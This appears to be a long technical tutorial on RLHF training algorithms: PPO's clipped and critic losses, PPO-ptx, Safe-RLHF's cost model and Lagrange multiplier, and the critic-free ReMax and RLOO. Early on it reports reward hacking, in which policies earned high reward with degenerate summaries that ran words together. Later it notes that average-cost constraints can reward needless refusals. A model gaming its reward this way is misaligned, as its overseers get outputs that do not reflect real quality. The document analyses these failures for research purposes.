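The original evidence for clipping comes from seven simulated robot tasks. Schulman et al. scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Without any limit on the ratio, the average was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task. With clipping, it was 0.76 for ε = 0.1, 0.82 for 0.2 and 0.70 for 0.3. They also tried a KL penalty that kept the actor near the old policy, and its best version scored 0.74. At its best, clipping did much better than no limit but only slightly better than the penalty, and each figure averages only 21 runs of small networks. Ouyang et al. and Huang et al. still used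 ε = 0.2 for language models.

Clipping and the KL penalty in the robot experiments both restrain the actor relative to the old policy, which changes with every batch, whereas the KL penalty in the rewards restrains it relative to the reference policy. Small changes in each batch can therefore still take the actor far from the reference policy over a whole run. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with 1-billion-parameter models, the KL divergence from the reference policy reached about 50 and 85 despite clipping. Those runs earned more reward than the others, even after the penalty, but the reward did not reflect the quality of the summaries. The summaries ran words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5, which served as the judge, preferred them to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

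### Reusing a batch

Generating responses is expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. An epoch is one pass through the whole batch, and a minibatch is the part of it used for one step. In simplified code, with the pretraining loss left out, the training stage looks like this:

```
for epoch in range(num_epochs):
    for mb in shuffle_and_split(batch):

        ratio = exp(actor.log_probs(mb) - mb.old_log_probs)
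        limited = clip(ratio, 1 - eps, 1 + eps)
        actor_loss = -mean(min(ratio * mb.advantages,
                               limited * mb.advantages))
        actor.step(actor_loss)

        errors = critic.values(mb) - mb.returns
        critic_loss = 0.5 * mean(errors ** 2)
        critic.step(critic_loss)
```

The old log-probabilities, advantages and returns are fixed numbers from the preparation stage. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) likewise describes PPO as one estimate of the advantages followed by an inner optimisation loop. Recomputing the advantages after updating the critic would lose information. In the extreme case given in the GAE paper, the critic fits the batch perfectly, every one-step error becomes zero, and the actor has nothing left to learn from.

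At the first step, the current actor and the old policy are the same model, so every ratio is 1. The gradient still isn't zero, because the old probability is a constant and the derivative of π_t / π_old,t at that point equals the derivative of log π_t. The first step is therefore the same as a step with the simple loss, and clipping has no effect on it. For response 1, the actor loss is −(1.831 + 1.422 + 0.960) / 3 = −1.404.

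If later steps raise the three log-probabilities from −0.5, −1.0 and −0.2 to about −0.24, −0.90 and −0.15, the ratios become 1.30, 1.11 and 1.05. When response 1 is used again, its first token contributes no gradient because its ratio is above the limit, but the other two tokens still do.

Checking for the ratio of 1 is a useful way to test the code. The check fails if dropout is on, because dropout switches off random parts of the network and so changes the log-probabilities each time. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off for this reason. The check can also fail if the old log-probabilities come from the generation software instead of the trainer.

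OpenAI used each response in only one of its eight updates per batch. Huang and colleagues used each batch of 512 as a single minibatch and went through it four times, so they used each response in four updates. Every response has a ratio of 1 on their first pass, while in OpenAI's setup only the responses in the first minibatch do.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested these sizes on their 1.3-billion-parameter model. Of the batch sizes from 64 to 1,024, 512 did best in human evaluations. Minibatches of 32 were slightly better than minibatches of 64, but they chose 64 because it made better use of the GPUs.

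### The critic loss

The critic learns by ordinary regression. Its loss is the squared difference between its current values and the returns, averaged over the tokens and usually halved:

```
critic loss = ½ · mean( (V_t − return_t)² )

            = ½ · (1.831² + 1.422² + 0.960²) / 3 = 1.05
```

At the first step, the critic's errors are the same size as the advantages, because each return is the old value plus the advantage. After that they differ, because the critic's values change and the advantages don't. A gradient step raises all three values of response 1. If the actor generates a similar response again, the critic will predict a higher total, and the same score will produce a smaller advantage.

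Some implementations use the plain sum of the later rewards as the return, which would be 2.95, 2.97 and 2.96 here. Schulman and colleagues tried both kinds of target in their robot experiments and noticed no difference.

The critic can also change too much on one batch. The usual clipped loss compares its new value with the one from the preparation stage:

```
V_clip,t = V_old,t + clip(V_t − V_old,t, −ε_v, ε_v)

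critic loss = ½ · mean( max( (V_t − return_t)²,
                             (V_clip,t − return_t)² ) )
```

The first token has an old value of 1.0 and a return of 2.831. With ε_v = 0.2, if the critic's new value rises to 1.5, the clipped value is 1.2. The squared errors are 1.77 without clipping and 2.66 with it. The loss uses the larger error, which no longer depends on the new value, so the gradient is zero. If the value falls to 0.5 instead, the unclipped error is larger, and the gradient pushes the value back up. Taking the maximum here serves the same purpose as taking the minimum in the actor loss.

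However, an ε of 0.2 means 20% of a probability for the actor but 0.2 points of reward for the critic. When scores vary by several points, this limit slows the critic, which would need about ten batches to move its estimate from 1.0 to 2.831. Huang and colleagues used a limit of 0.2 on the critic, but *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the plain squared error and reports stable training with a deliberately simple implementation, which suggests that clipping the critic is optional.

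When the actor and critic share weights, the PPO paper adds their losses together, with the critic's multiplied by a coefficient. It also allows a bonus for entropy, meaning randomness in the actor's choices, to encourage exploration. When the actor and critic are separate models, as in InstructGPT, each can have its own loss and learning rate.

### The pretraining loss in PPO-ptx

PPO made InstructGPT more helpful but worse at some tasks that GPT-3 already did well, including reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI called this loss of ability an alignment tax. To reduce it, Ouyang and colleagues added a third loss, and named the resulting method PPO-ptx:

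```
total actor loss = PPO actor loss
                   − c · mean( log π(pretraining text) )
```

The new term is the ordinary language-modelling loss. It trains the actor to predict text from GPT-3's original training data and doesn't use a reward. For each minibatch, the software computed the PPO gradient and then the pretraining gradient, multiplied the second by c = 27.8, and added the two before updating the weights. The paper calls this coefficient γ, but it is unrelated to the discount factor.

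The results below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible ending (%) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

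PPO-ptx recovered most of the lost performance, and the labelers liked its responses about as much as those from plain PPO. But when OpenAI trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its results on DROP and SQuADv2 gradually fell slightly below GPT-3's.

OpenAI also tried the simpler fix of strengthening the KL penalty. It raised β to 2.0, a hundred times its normal value, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the pretrained GPT model as the reference. The regressions remained, and the reward dropped sharply. The penalty probably failed because it compares the two models only on responses to the RL prompts, whereas the pretraining loss covers a much wider range of text.

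To compute the extra loss, OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every RL episode, which doubled the training time. With four, the actor's predictions of pretraining text often got worse during training. With 32, early results looked better, but training took several times as long. The pretraining text made PPO less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, every run with a learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged in the tests on the two smaller models. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) lists the ptx objective as one option for the actor update, and Lambert still includes pretraining gradients among the tools for controlling RL.

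### Implementation choices that change the results

Two programs that use the same formulas can still train very different models. Huang and colleagues documented more than 20 details of their pipeline. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Three of the details directly affect the advantages.

The first is the critic's starting point. Huang and colleagues and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* follow InstructGPT in copying the reward model. This gives the critic some initial information about which responses people like, and Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which it greatly improved the actor's first gradients. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open post-training recipe, does the same even though its rewards come from programs that verify answers. It also reports trying to start the critic from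 a language model trained directly on preferences, without a reward model.

A reward model makes a poor critic at first, because it was trained only on the score at the end token. Huang and colleagues found that a reward model's outputs at the other tokens were almost all negative. In one response, the output was −4.87 after the first token and 0.65 at the end. If a critic started with those values and λ were 1, the second token would get an advantage of about 5.5, even though the response scored only 0.65. The critic has to unlearn these values early in training.

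The second choice, advantage normalisation (also called whitening), probably helps with this problem. It subtracts the mean of the advantages from each one and divides the result by their standard deviation. This removes any error that raises all the advantages equally. It also stops the size of the gradient from depending on the scale of the reward model's scores, so a learning rate that works for one reward model is more likely to work for another.

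Normalisation can reverse the sign of an advantage. If response 1 were the whole batch, its advantages of 1.831, 1.422 and 0.960 would become 1.20, 0.05 and −1.25. The last token led to a better result than the critic predicted, but PPO would now make it less likely because its advantage is below the batch average. In a real batch with thousands of tokens, the same happens to any token whose advantage is positive but below the average.

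*Tulu 3* and Huang and colleagues both normalise advantages, as does Hugging Face's TRL library, according to *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025). That paper claims the step is important, but wide use is weaker evidence of this than a comparison of training with and without it. Huang and colleagues made such a comparison for a related step, whitening the rewards before computing the advantages. Whitening led to shorter summaries with a lower win rate, but the difference in win rate mostly disappeared when they compared summaries of similar length.

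The third choice is how to score responses that do not end. Generation stops at a maximum length, and a response cut off there has no end token. The reward model only learned to score end tokens, so its score for such a response is meaningless. The usual solution is to replace that score with a fixed low number, which Huang and colleagues call the EOS (end-of-sequence) trick. They used −1, while *Unpacking DPO and PPO* and *Tulu 3* use −10.

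If response 1 had been cut off, its advantages would change as follows:

| Score | Advantage of token 1 | Advantage of token 2 | Advantage of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (complete response) | 1.831 | 1.422 | 0.960 |
| −1 (cut off) | −1.779 | −2.378 | −3.040 |
| −10 (cut off) | −9.902 | −10.928 | −12.040 |

The right score for an unfinished response depends on the scale of the other scores. Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter reward model gave scores from about −5.5 to 8.3, so an unfinished summary given −1 could still score higher than a bad finished one. A score of −10 prevents this. But when the advantages are normalised, a few such extreme scores increase the standard deviation and shrink the differences between the other responses' advantages.

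Before RL begins, the actor also needs to learn to end its responses. Many programs also use the end token as padding. Supervised fine-tuning then masks the real end tokens along with the padding, so the model never learns to produce them. Huang and colleagues warn that models trained this way often keep generating text until they reach the length limit. The researchers used a separate padding token, and their final models always learned to end their summaries.

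## How does Safe-RLHF add a safety constraint to the pipeline?

PPO, as described so far, maximises a single score. The people who compare responses care about several qualities, including helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. For example, a detailed answer to a dangerous question is helpful but harmful. A reward model trained on overall preferences combines both qualities into one number. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harmfulness. The actor maximises reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

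### A limit on the average cost

In its strictest form, the problem requires every possible response to have a cost of 0 or less. Dai and colleagues considered that hard to guarantee with RL, so they limited the average instead:

```
maximise     J_R = average reward
subject to   J_C = average cost + d ≤ 0
```

The constant d sets how strict the limit is. The average cost may be at most 0 when d = 0, and at most −3 when d = 3.

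Gradient descent has no direct way to handle a constraint, so the method uses a Lagrangian, which turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight:

```
min over the actor, max over λ ≥ 0:   −J_R + λ · J_C
```

This λ is the Lagrange multiplier, not the λ in GAE. It sets how many points of reward are needed to offset one point of cost. While the average cost is above the limit, J_C is positive, and raising λ makes the expression larger. λ therefore rises until the actor brings the average cost down to the limit. Once J_C is negative, λ falls towards 0 and the actor's training depends more on reward.

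### The cost model

The constraint only makes sense if a cost of 0 has a fixed meaning. An ordinary reward model doesn't give 0 a fixed meaning, because only the differences between its scores matter. Dai and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers first label each response as safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. The crowdworkers then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

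The cost model's loss uses both kinds of data:

```
loss = − log σ(C_more − C_less)
       − log σ(s_more · C_more)
       − log σ(s_less · C_less)
```

C_more is the cost of the response that the crowdworker ranked as more harmful, and C_less is the cost of the other. The label s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. The first line is the usual comparison loss, and the other two train the model to give unsafe responses positive costs and safe ones negative costs.

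Suppose one response in a pair is unsafe and the other safe. The table shows the loss for two sets of costs with the same gap.

| Costs | Comparison term | Label terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −1 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 12 and 9 | 0.05 | 9.00 | 9.05 |

The comparison term is the same for both sets of costs, but the label terms heavily penalise a cost of 9 for a safe response. With the label terms, each cost also corresponds to a predicted probability of an unsafe label, which is 88% for a cost of 2 and 5% for a cost of −3.

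The labels also helped training because crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness (69%) and safety (67%) separately than when they gave one overall preference (62%).

### What each stage gains

Generation stays the same. Preparation gains a forward pass of the cost model and another of a cost critic, which predicts the cost still to come just as PPO's critic predicts the reward. The software then runs GAE twice. In simplified code:

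```
# Stage 2: preparation, in addition to PPO's computations
costs         = cost_model.forward(prompts, responses)
cost_values   = cost_critic.forward(prompts, responses)
adv_r, ret_r  = gae(rewards, reward_values)
adv_c, ret_c  = gae(costs, cost_values)

# Stage 3: training
actor.update(adv_r, adv_c, lam, pretrain_batch)
reward_critic.update(ret_r)
cost_critic.update(ret_c)
lam = update_multiplier(lam, average_cost)
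```

The cost critic uses the same squared-error loss as the reward critic, with cost returns as the target. The pretraining loss follows PPO-ptx. Dai and colleagues could not access the pretraining data of their base model, LLaMA, so they used the instruction-following examples from its supervised fine-tuning instead.

The method therefore needs six models and trains three of them: the actor, the reward critic and the cost critic. A launch script from PKU-Alignment, the Peking University team that released the Safe-RLHF code, has separate settings for the two critics and by default starts them as copies of the reward model and the cost model, respectively.

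The short Safe-RLHF program printed in HybridFlow leaves out the cost critic. It has only one call to compute values and one to update a critic, so the cost advantages have no learned baseline. A single critic could predict reward minus λ times cost, but its target would change whenever λ did. A full implementation needs a second critic and two more calls. HybridFlow also mentions only the additional cost model when it reports Safe-RLHF's speed, so its measurements probably understate the work and memory the complete method requires.

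### Splitting the KL penalty

The software places the cost on the last token, like the reward model's score. It splits the KL penalty, putting half into the rewards and half into the costs:

```
reward_t = (R, if t is the last token; otherwise 0)
           − (β/2) · (log π_t − log π_ref,t)

cost_t   = (C, if t is the last token; otherwise 0)
           + (β/2) · (log π_t − log π_ref,t)
```

Suppose the cost model gives response 1 from the running example a cost of 6, so the response with the highest score is also harmful. With β = 0.1, its tokens get these numbers:

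| Token | Log-probability difference | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2.980 | 6.020 |

The reason for the split lies in the actor loss, which subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and divides the result by 1 + λ. For the last token, that gives:

```
(reward_t − λ · cost_t) / (1 + λ)
    = (R − λC) / (1 + λ) − (β/2) · (log π_t − log π_ref,t)
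```

The penalty has a weight of β/2 whatever the value of λ. If the whole penalty were in the reward, its weight would be β / (1 + λ), so the pull towards the reference policy would weaken as safety problems raised λ. Because of the split, β = 0.1, the value Dai and colleagues used, has the same effect as 0.05 in ordinary PPO.

### The combined actor loss

The paper defines one clipped loss for the reward advantages A_R and one for the cost advantages A_C, then combines them:

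```
L_R = − mean( min( ratio_t · A_R,t , clip(ratio_t) · A_R,t ) )
L_C = − mean( min( ratio_t · A_C,t , clip(ratio_t) · A_C,t ) )

actor loss = (L_R − λ · L_C) / (1 + λ) + c · pretraining loss
```

When the ratio is 1, this is the same as training with a single advantage, (A_R − λ · A_C) / (1 + λ). For example, suppose a token has a reward advantage of 1.8, close to that of the first token of response 1, and a cost advantage of 0.8.

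| λ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.25 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.28 |

At λ = 1 the optimiser makes the token more likely, and at λ = 4 it makes it less likely. The reward and cost advantages are the same in both cases, and only the relative weight on cost differs. Dividing by 1 + λ makes the two weights sum to 1. Without this division, the combined advantage at λ = 4 would be −1.4, and raising λ would act like raising the learning rate.

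### A problem with the printed formula

The formula for L_C uses the same minimum as PPO. PPO takes the minimum because it maximises the advantage term, so the smaller value is the more cautious estimate. Cost is minimised, so the larger value is the more cautious one, and taking the minimum makes the limits on the ratio have the opposite of their intended effect. The table shows this for the token above at λ = 4, where the token should become less likely, with the ratio limited to between 0.8 and 1.2. A negative number means the gradient lowers the token's probability.

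| Ratio | Printed formula | Maximum for the cost term | One merged advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0 | −0.64 | −0.28 |
| 1.0 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| 0.7 | −0.28 | +0.36 | 0 |

If the token has mistakenly become 30% more likely, the printed formula doesn't correct it. If the token has already become 30% less likely, the formula keeps pushing its probability down. Clipping should allow the correction in the first case and stop the push in the second.

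Replacing the minimum with a maximum in L_C only partly solves the problem. At a ratio of 0.7, clipping zeroes the cost term's gradient but not the reward term's, so the update starts to raise the probability of a token whose combined advantage is negative. Combining the advantages first and clipping once avoids both problems.

Other PKU-Alignment libraries do merge the two advantages first. The example in Safe Policy Optimization's *Lagrangian Methods* subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage and divides the result by 1 + λ, and OmniSafe's Lagrangian version of PPO uses the same expression. Both are general libraries for RL with safety constraints, so they are only indirect evidence of how the code behind the Safe-RLHF experiments combined the two terms.

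The difference may not have affected those experiments. Each device generated 32 responses at a time and accumulated gradients over 64 responses in the first round and 128 in later rounds before updating the weights. If the trainer used each response once, as PKU-Alignment's launch script does, the actor had the same weights when it trained on a response as when it generated it. Every ratio was then 1, so all three versions gave the same gradient. The difference would affect training that takes several steps per batch, as InstructGPT's did.

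### How the multiplier changes

After updating the actor, the software updates λ:

```
ln λ_(k+1) = ln λ_k + α · λ_k · J_C
```

Here α is a learning rate, and the software estimates J_C from a moving average of recent costs. With α = 0.04, λ = 1 and an average cost one point above the limit, ln λ rises from 0 to 0.04, so λ rises to 1.041.

Safe-RLHF updates λ by gradient ascent on ln λ, which keeps λ positive without an explicit check. This also makes the size of each update depend on λ. A J_C of 1 moves λ from 4 to 4.69, but only from 0.1 to 0.1004. After a long safe period λ may be close to 0, and if the actor then becomes harmful, the penalty grows back slowly. Going from 0.1 back to 1 would take about 225 updates at a constant J_C of 1. The more common rule, described in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, adds α · J_C to λ directly and would need 23 updates at the same learning rate.

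### The Beaver experiments

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of Safe-RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter reproduction of Alpaca, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, they generated three to six responses per prompt with the latest model, had crowdworkers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and ran RL. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the model themselves and added the prompts that exposed weaknesses. One such prompt asked for the ideal murder weapon. Beaver-v1 suggested several weapons while declining to answer, but Beaver-v3 refused without suggesting any.

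Dai and colleagues set the cost limit at 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers marked 53.08% of the original model's responses as harmful and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Evaluators also compared pairs of responses, and Dai and colleagues used these comparisons to calculate scores with Elo, the rating system used in chess. The table gives Beaver-v3's Elo gains over the original model and the win rate each gain implies.

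| Evaluator | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +245 (80%) | +268 (82%) |
| Crowdworkers | +364 (89%) | +238 (80%) |

Both measures improved by a large amount, but the improvement doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because each of the three rounds also added new labels and new scoring models, and the later rounds added attack prompts.

Three comparisons help show which parts of Safe-RLHF mattered. In the first, Dai and colleagues collected a single overall preference for the first-round responses and trained with ordinary PPO. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe-RLHF.

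The second comparison kept both scoring models but fixed the weight on cost, so that the actor maximised reward minus ν times cost. It covered seven values of ν between 0.01 and 100. Values of 0.5 and below, and of 5 and above, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe-RLHF. This is the most direct evidence for an adjustable λ, although GPT-4 was the only judge and the comparison included no value between 2 and 5.

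The third replaced the cost model with the raw output of a safety classifier trained on the labels but not the rankings. Harmlessness improved much less. A classifier only has to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, whereas rankings also teach the cost model which of two unsafe responses is worse, and the actor needs that information to improve gradually.

The cost model classified 96% of test responses correctly in the first round, but only 85% and 86% in the next two, when the data included responses from safer models and prompts written to defeat them. All these results come from a small 2023 model in single-turn conversations. They show that the method can work, but provide little evidence of how it compares with the safety training of current models.

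### Safe on average

The constraint limits an average, so harmless responses can make up for harmful ones. Suppose the four sampled responses in the running example have these costs:

| Response | Score | Cost | Positive part of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

The average cost is 0, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though response 1 is clearly harmful. A stricter limit reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. To reach an average of −3, the actor could stop writing responses like response 1, or it could make the other three so cautious that each has a cost of −6. The second option leaves one response in four as harmful as before and makes the harmless ones less useful.

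Rectified versions of the constraint replace negative costs with 0 before averaging. In the example this average is 1.5, and it reaches 0 only when no response has a positive cost. Making Response 2 more cautious no longer lowers the average, so the constraint stops rewarding unnecessary refusals. However, the training signal is sparser, because the optimiser gets no information about how close responses below the boundary are to it.

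The average is also only an estimate. If 128 recent responses have a mean cost of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 4, the policy appears to meet the limit of 0, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the true average is about 0.4. High-confidence methods require this upper bound, rather than the mean, to stay below the limit. This protects against an unlucky sample of responses, but not against prompts unlike those in the sample. It also doesn't protect against errors in the cost model, because the bound is calculated from that model's outputs rather than from people's judgments of harm.

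### Oscillation

The multiplier can also make training unstable. λ keeps rising while the average cost is above its limit, so it is highest when the actor first meets the constraint. This high λ then pushes the cost well below the limit, often making responses less helpful. λ falls, the actor returns to more rewarding and more harmful responses, and the cycle can begin again. The moving average adds a delay, which makes overshooting more likely. In the earlier example, the optimiser switches between raising and lowering the token's probability each time λ crosses 2.25.

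Safe-RLHF adjusts λ automatically instead of using a fixed ν, but the developer still has to tune λ's starting value and learning rate. OmniSafe's documentation warns that results depend on both. Dai and colleagues changed both between rounds, starting λ at 1, then 0.5, then 1 again, and raising the learning rate α from 0.01 to 0.04 after the first round. PKU-Alignment's launch script caps λ at 5, which limits the harm from poor tuning but also stops λ from rising further if a violation persists.

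Fixed-penalty methods, including those described as certifiable, don't update λ. They multiply the positive part of the cost by a constant weight w, so the weight cannot oscillate. The fixed ν in the Beaver comparison, by contrast, kept rewarding the actor for making safe responses even safer. The guarantee depends on w being large enough. Response 1 scores one point more than response 2 and has a cost of 6, so any w above 0.17 makes response 2 the better choice. If response 1 had a cost of only 0.1, w would have to exceed 10.

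## How do ReMax and RLOO replace the critic with a baseline?

ReMax and RLOO remove the critic, one of PPO's four models. PPO needs the critic mainly for its baseline, which ReMax and RLOO instead compute from the actor's own responses to the same prompt. ReMax uses the score of one greedy response, and RLOO uses the average score of several sampled responses.

### REINFORCE and the baseline proof

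Both methods build on REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. For a language model, REINFORCE can treat a whole response as a single action. Let π(y) be the probability the actor gives to response y, and R(y) the reward for it. The average reward is a sum over all possible responses, and its gradient with respect to the actor's weights is:

```
∇ Σ_y π(y) · R(y)  =  Σ_y ∇π(y) · R(y)
                   =  Σ_y π(y) · ∇log π(y) · R(y)
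                   =  average of R(y) · ∇log π(y)
```

The second line uses the identity ∇π = π · ∇log π to turn the sum into an average over responses sampled from the actor, so a single sample is enough for an estimate. The software multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability by the response's reward and does not need to differentiate the reward model.

The estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. Suppose the actor can write only two responses, A and B, each with probability 0.5, and they score 13 and 11. The estimated gradient for A's logit is 6.5 if the actor samples A and −5.5 if it samples B. The average is 0.5, which correctly makes A more likely, but estimating it accurately would take many samples. Subtracting a baseline of 12 from both scores gives a gradient of 0.5 whichever response the actor samples.

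Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, give a short proof that subtracting a baseline b leaves the average gradient unchanged:

```
average of b · ∇log π(y)  =  b · Σ_y π(y) · ∇log π(y)
                          =  b · Σ_y ∇π(y)
                          =  b · ∇(Σ_y π(y))  =  b · ∇1  =  0
```

The first step moves b outside the sum, which requires b to be the same for every response the actor might have sampled. The baseline can therefore depend on the prompt and the actor's current weights, but not on the sampled response. If the baseline were the response's own score, every advantage would be 0 and the actor would learn nothing. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) points out that a weaker dependence on the response also biases the gradient and can lead to a worse policy.

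### Why RLHF may not need a critic

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ReMax*, argue that critics solve problems RLHF mostly doesn't have. They base this on three properties of RLHF:

- **Fast simulation.** A game of StarCraft II can take an hour, so a critic that predicts the result early saves a lot of time. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters usually take no more than 10 seconds to answer a prompt.
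- **Deterministic transitions.** In many RL tasks, the same action can have different results, and a critic averages over them. In RLHF, the next state is always the old text plus the new token, and the reward model always gives the same text the same score.
- **Rewards for whole responses.** The score arrives only at the end, so there are no intermediate rewards for a critic to learn from.

These properties fit short chat responses best. A model that calls tools can get different results from the same call, and a long chain of thought can take much longer than 10 seconds to generate.

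Plain REINFORCE still did badly in Li and colleagues' tests. With a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, the gradients grew rapidly and training diverged. With Llama-2-7B, training didn't diverge, but the rewards stayed low. Li and colleagues attribute these problems to the randomness of the actor's sampling, made worse by rewards that differ widely between prompts, from −14.25 to 7.25 in one minibatch. Subtracting a baseline for each prompt removes much of the difference between prompts.

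### One iteration of ReMax

ReMax takes its name from REINFORCE and the argmax operator, which picks the most likely token. Rennie and colleagues had already used the same baseline to train image-captioning models, raising the best result on a standard benchmark from 104.9 to 114.7. In simplified code, with the KL penalty left out, an iteration looks like this:

```
# Stage 1: generation
responses = actor.generate(prompts)
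greedy    = actor.generate(prompts, greedy=True)

# Stage 2: preparation
advantages = reward_model(prompts, responses)
             - reward_model(prompts, greedy)

# Stage 3: training
log_probs = actor.log_probs(prompts, responses)
loss = -mean(advantages * log_probs.sum(over="tokens"))
actor.step(loss)
```

The reward model runs on both responses, but the actor trains only on the sampled one. The software computes no values or returns and never updates a critic.

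In the running example, the greedy response scores 2. If the actor samples response 1, which scores 3, the advantage is 3 − 2 = +1, and all three of its tokens become more likely. If it samples response 3, which scores 0, the advantage is −2. Unlike PPO, ReMax gives all three tokens of response 1 the same advantage before the KL penalty.

ReMax puts the KL penalty in the reward. Li and colleagues describe two versions. The one-step version charges each token only for its own log-probability difference, while the full-step version also charges it for the differences of all later tokens, as PPO does. With β = 0.1, the tokens of response 1 get these training weights:

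| Token | Log-probability difference | One-step | Full-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The full-step version accounts for how an early token changes the divergence later, but it is noisier. It also restrains the actor more strongly, so Li and colleagues lowered β from 0.1 to 0.01 to get similar performance from the two versions.

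The original ReMax takes one gradient step on newly sampled responses, so it has no older policy to correct for and uses no importance ratio or clipping. ReMax removes four PPO settings: the clipping limit, the λ in GAE, the critic's learning rate and the number of epochs. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes ReMax differently, with an importance ratio and the KL penalty moved into the loss.

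The proof also assumes that the actor samples from its full probability distribution. In their Llama experiments, Li and colleagues used top-p sampling with a limit of 0.9, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step. The gradient was therefore only approximately unbiased.

### The cost of the greedy response

ReMax runs a second round of generation instead of training a critic. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues calculate that PPO needs 319 GB of GPU memory and ReMax needs 172 GB, which is 46% less. They count 147 GB for each trainable model, such as the critic, and 12.6 GB for each frozen one.

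Both methods were also timed on four 80 GB GPUs. PPO fitted in their memory only with offloading, which keeps the optimiser's running statistics in the computer's main memory and slows each update. The generation and backward times below are for one iteration.

| Method | Offloading | Batch size | Generation | Backward pass and update | One epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 112 | 4.7 s | 24.6 s | 2.9 hours |
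| ReMax | Yes | 152 | 10.4 s | 14.0 s | 2.0 hours |
| ReMax | No | 96 | 9.2 s | 4.0 s | 1.8 hours |
| ReMax, shorter greedy response | No | 96 | 6.8 s | 3.8 s | 1.4 hours |

Comparing best times, ReMax with full-length greedy responses is 1.6 times as fast as PPO. Much of this gain comes from ReMax fitting in memory without offloading. Without offloading, one round of generation takes about 4.6 seconds and updating one model takes about 4.0. If PPO had also fitted, its one round of generation and two updates would have taken about 12.6 seconds, slightly less than ReMax's 13.2. Replacing critic training with a second round of generation saves time only if the generation is faster, which becomes less likely as responses get longer.

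In the last row of the table, the greedy response is shortened from 256 tokens to 128. Performance stayed about the same at 128 tokens but fell significantly at 64. The shorter baseline doesn't bias the gradient, because it still doesn't depend on the sampled response. Shortening suits reward models that can roughly score half an answer, but a program that checks the final answer would usually give a truncated solution 0.

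### RLOO

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) needs no greedy response. The actor samples k responses to each prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the other k − 1. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied this existing estimator to RLHF. For the running example, with the KL penalty left out:

| Response | Score | RLOO baseline | RLOO advantage | ReMax advantage |
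|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.333 | +2.667 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.667 | +1.333 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.333 | −1.333 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | 1.667 | −2.667 | −3 |

The baseline for response 1 is (2 + 0 − 1) / 3. It doesn't include response 1's own score, and the actor samples the responses independently, so the baseline proof applies.

The RLOO advantages add up to 0. Each one equals the response's score minus the group average, multiplied by k / (k − 1), as the formulas in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) imply. Response 1 scores 2 points above the group average of 1, so its advantage is 4/3 × 2 ≈ 2.667. Using the average of all four scores as the baseline would break the independence rule, but here it would only shrink the expected gradient by a quarter without changing its direction. GRPO uses that average and, in its original form, also divides by the group's standard deviation.

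The code subtracts the KL penalty before it computes the baselines:

```
kl        = (log_probs - ref_log_probs).sum(over="tokens")
rewards   = scores - beta * kl
baselines = (rewards.sum(over="group") - rewards) / (k - 1)
loss      = -mean((rewards - baselines)
                  * log_probs.sum(over="tokens"))
```

With β = 0.1, the reward for response 1 is 2.95, and all its tokens share one advantage. With two responses, RLOO makes the one with the higher reward more likely and the other less likely, weighting both updates by the difference between their rewards.

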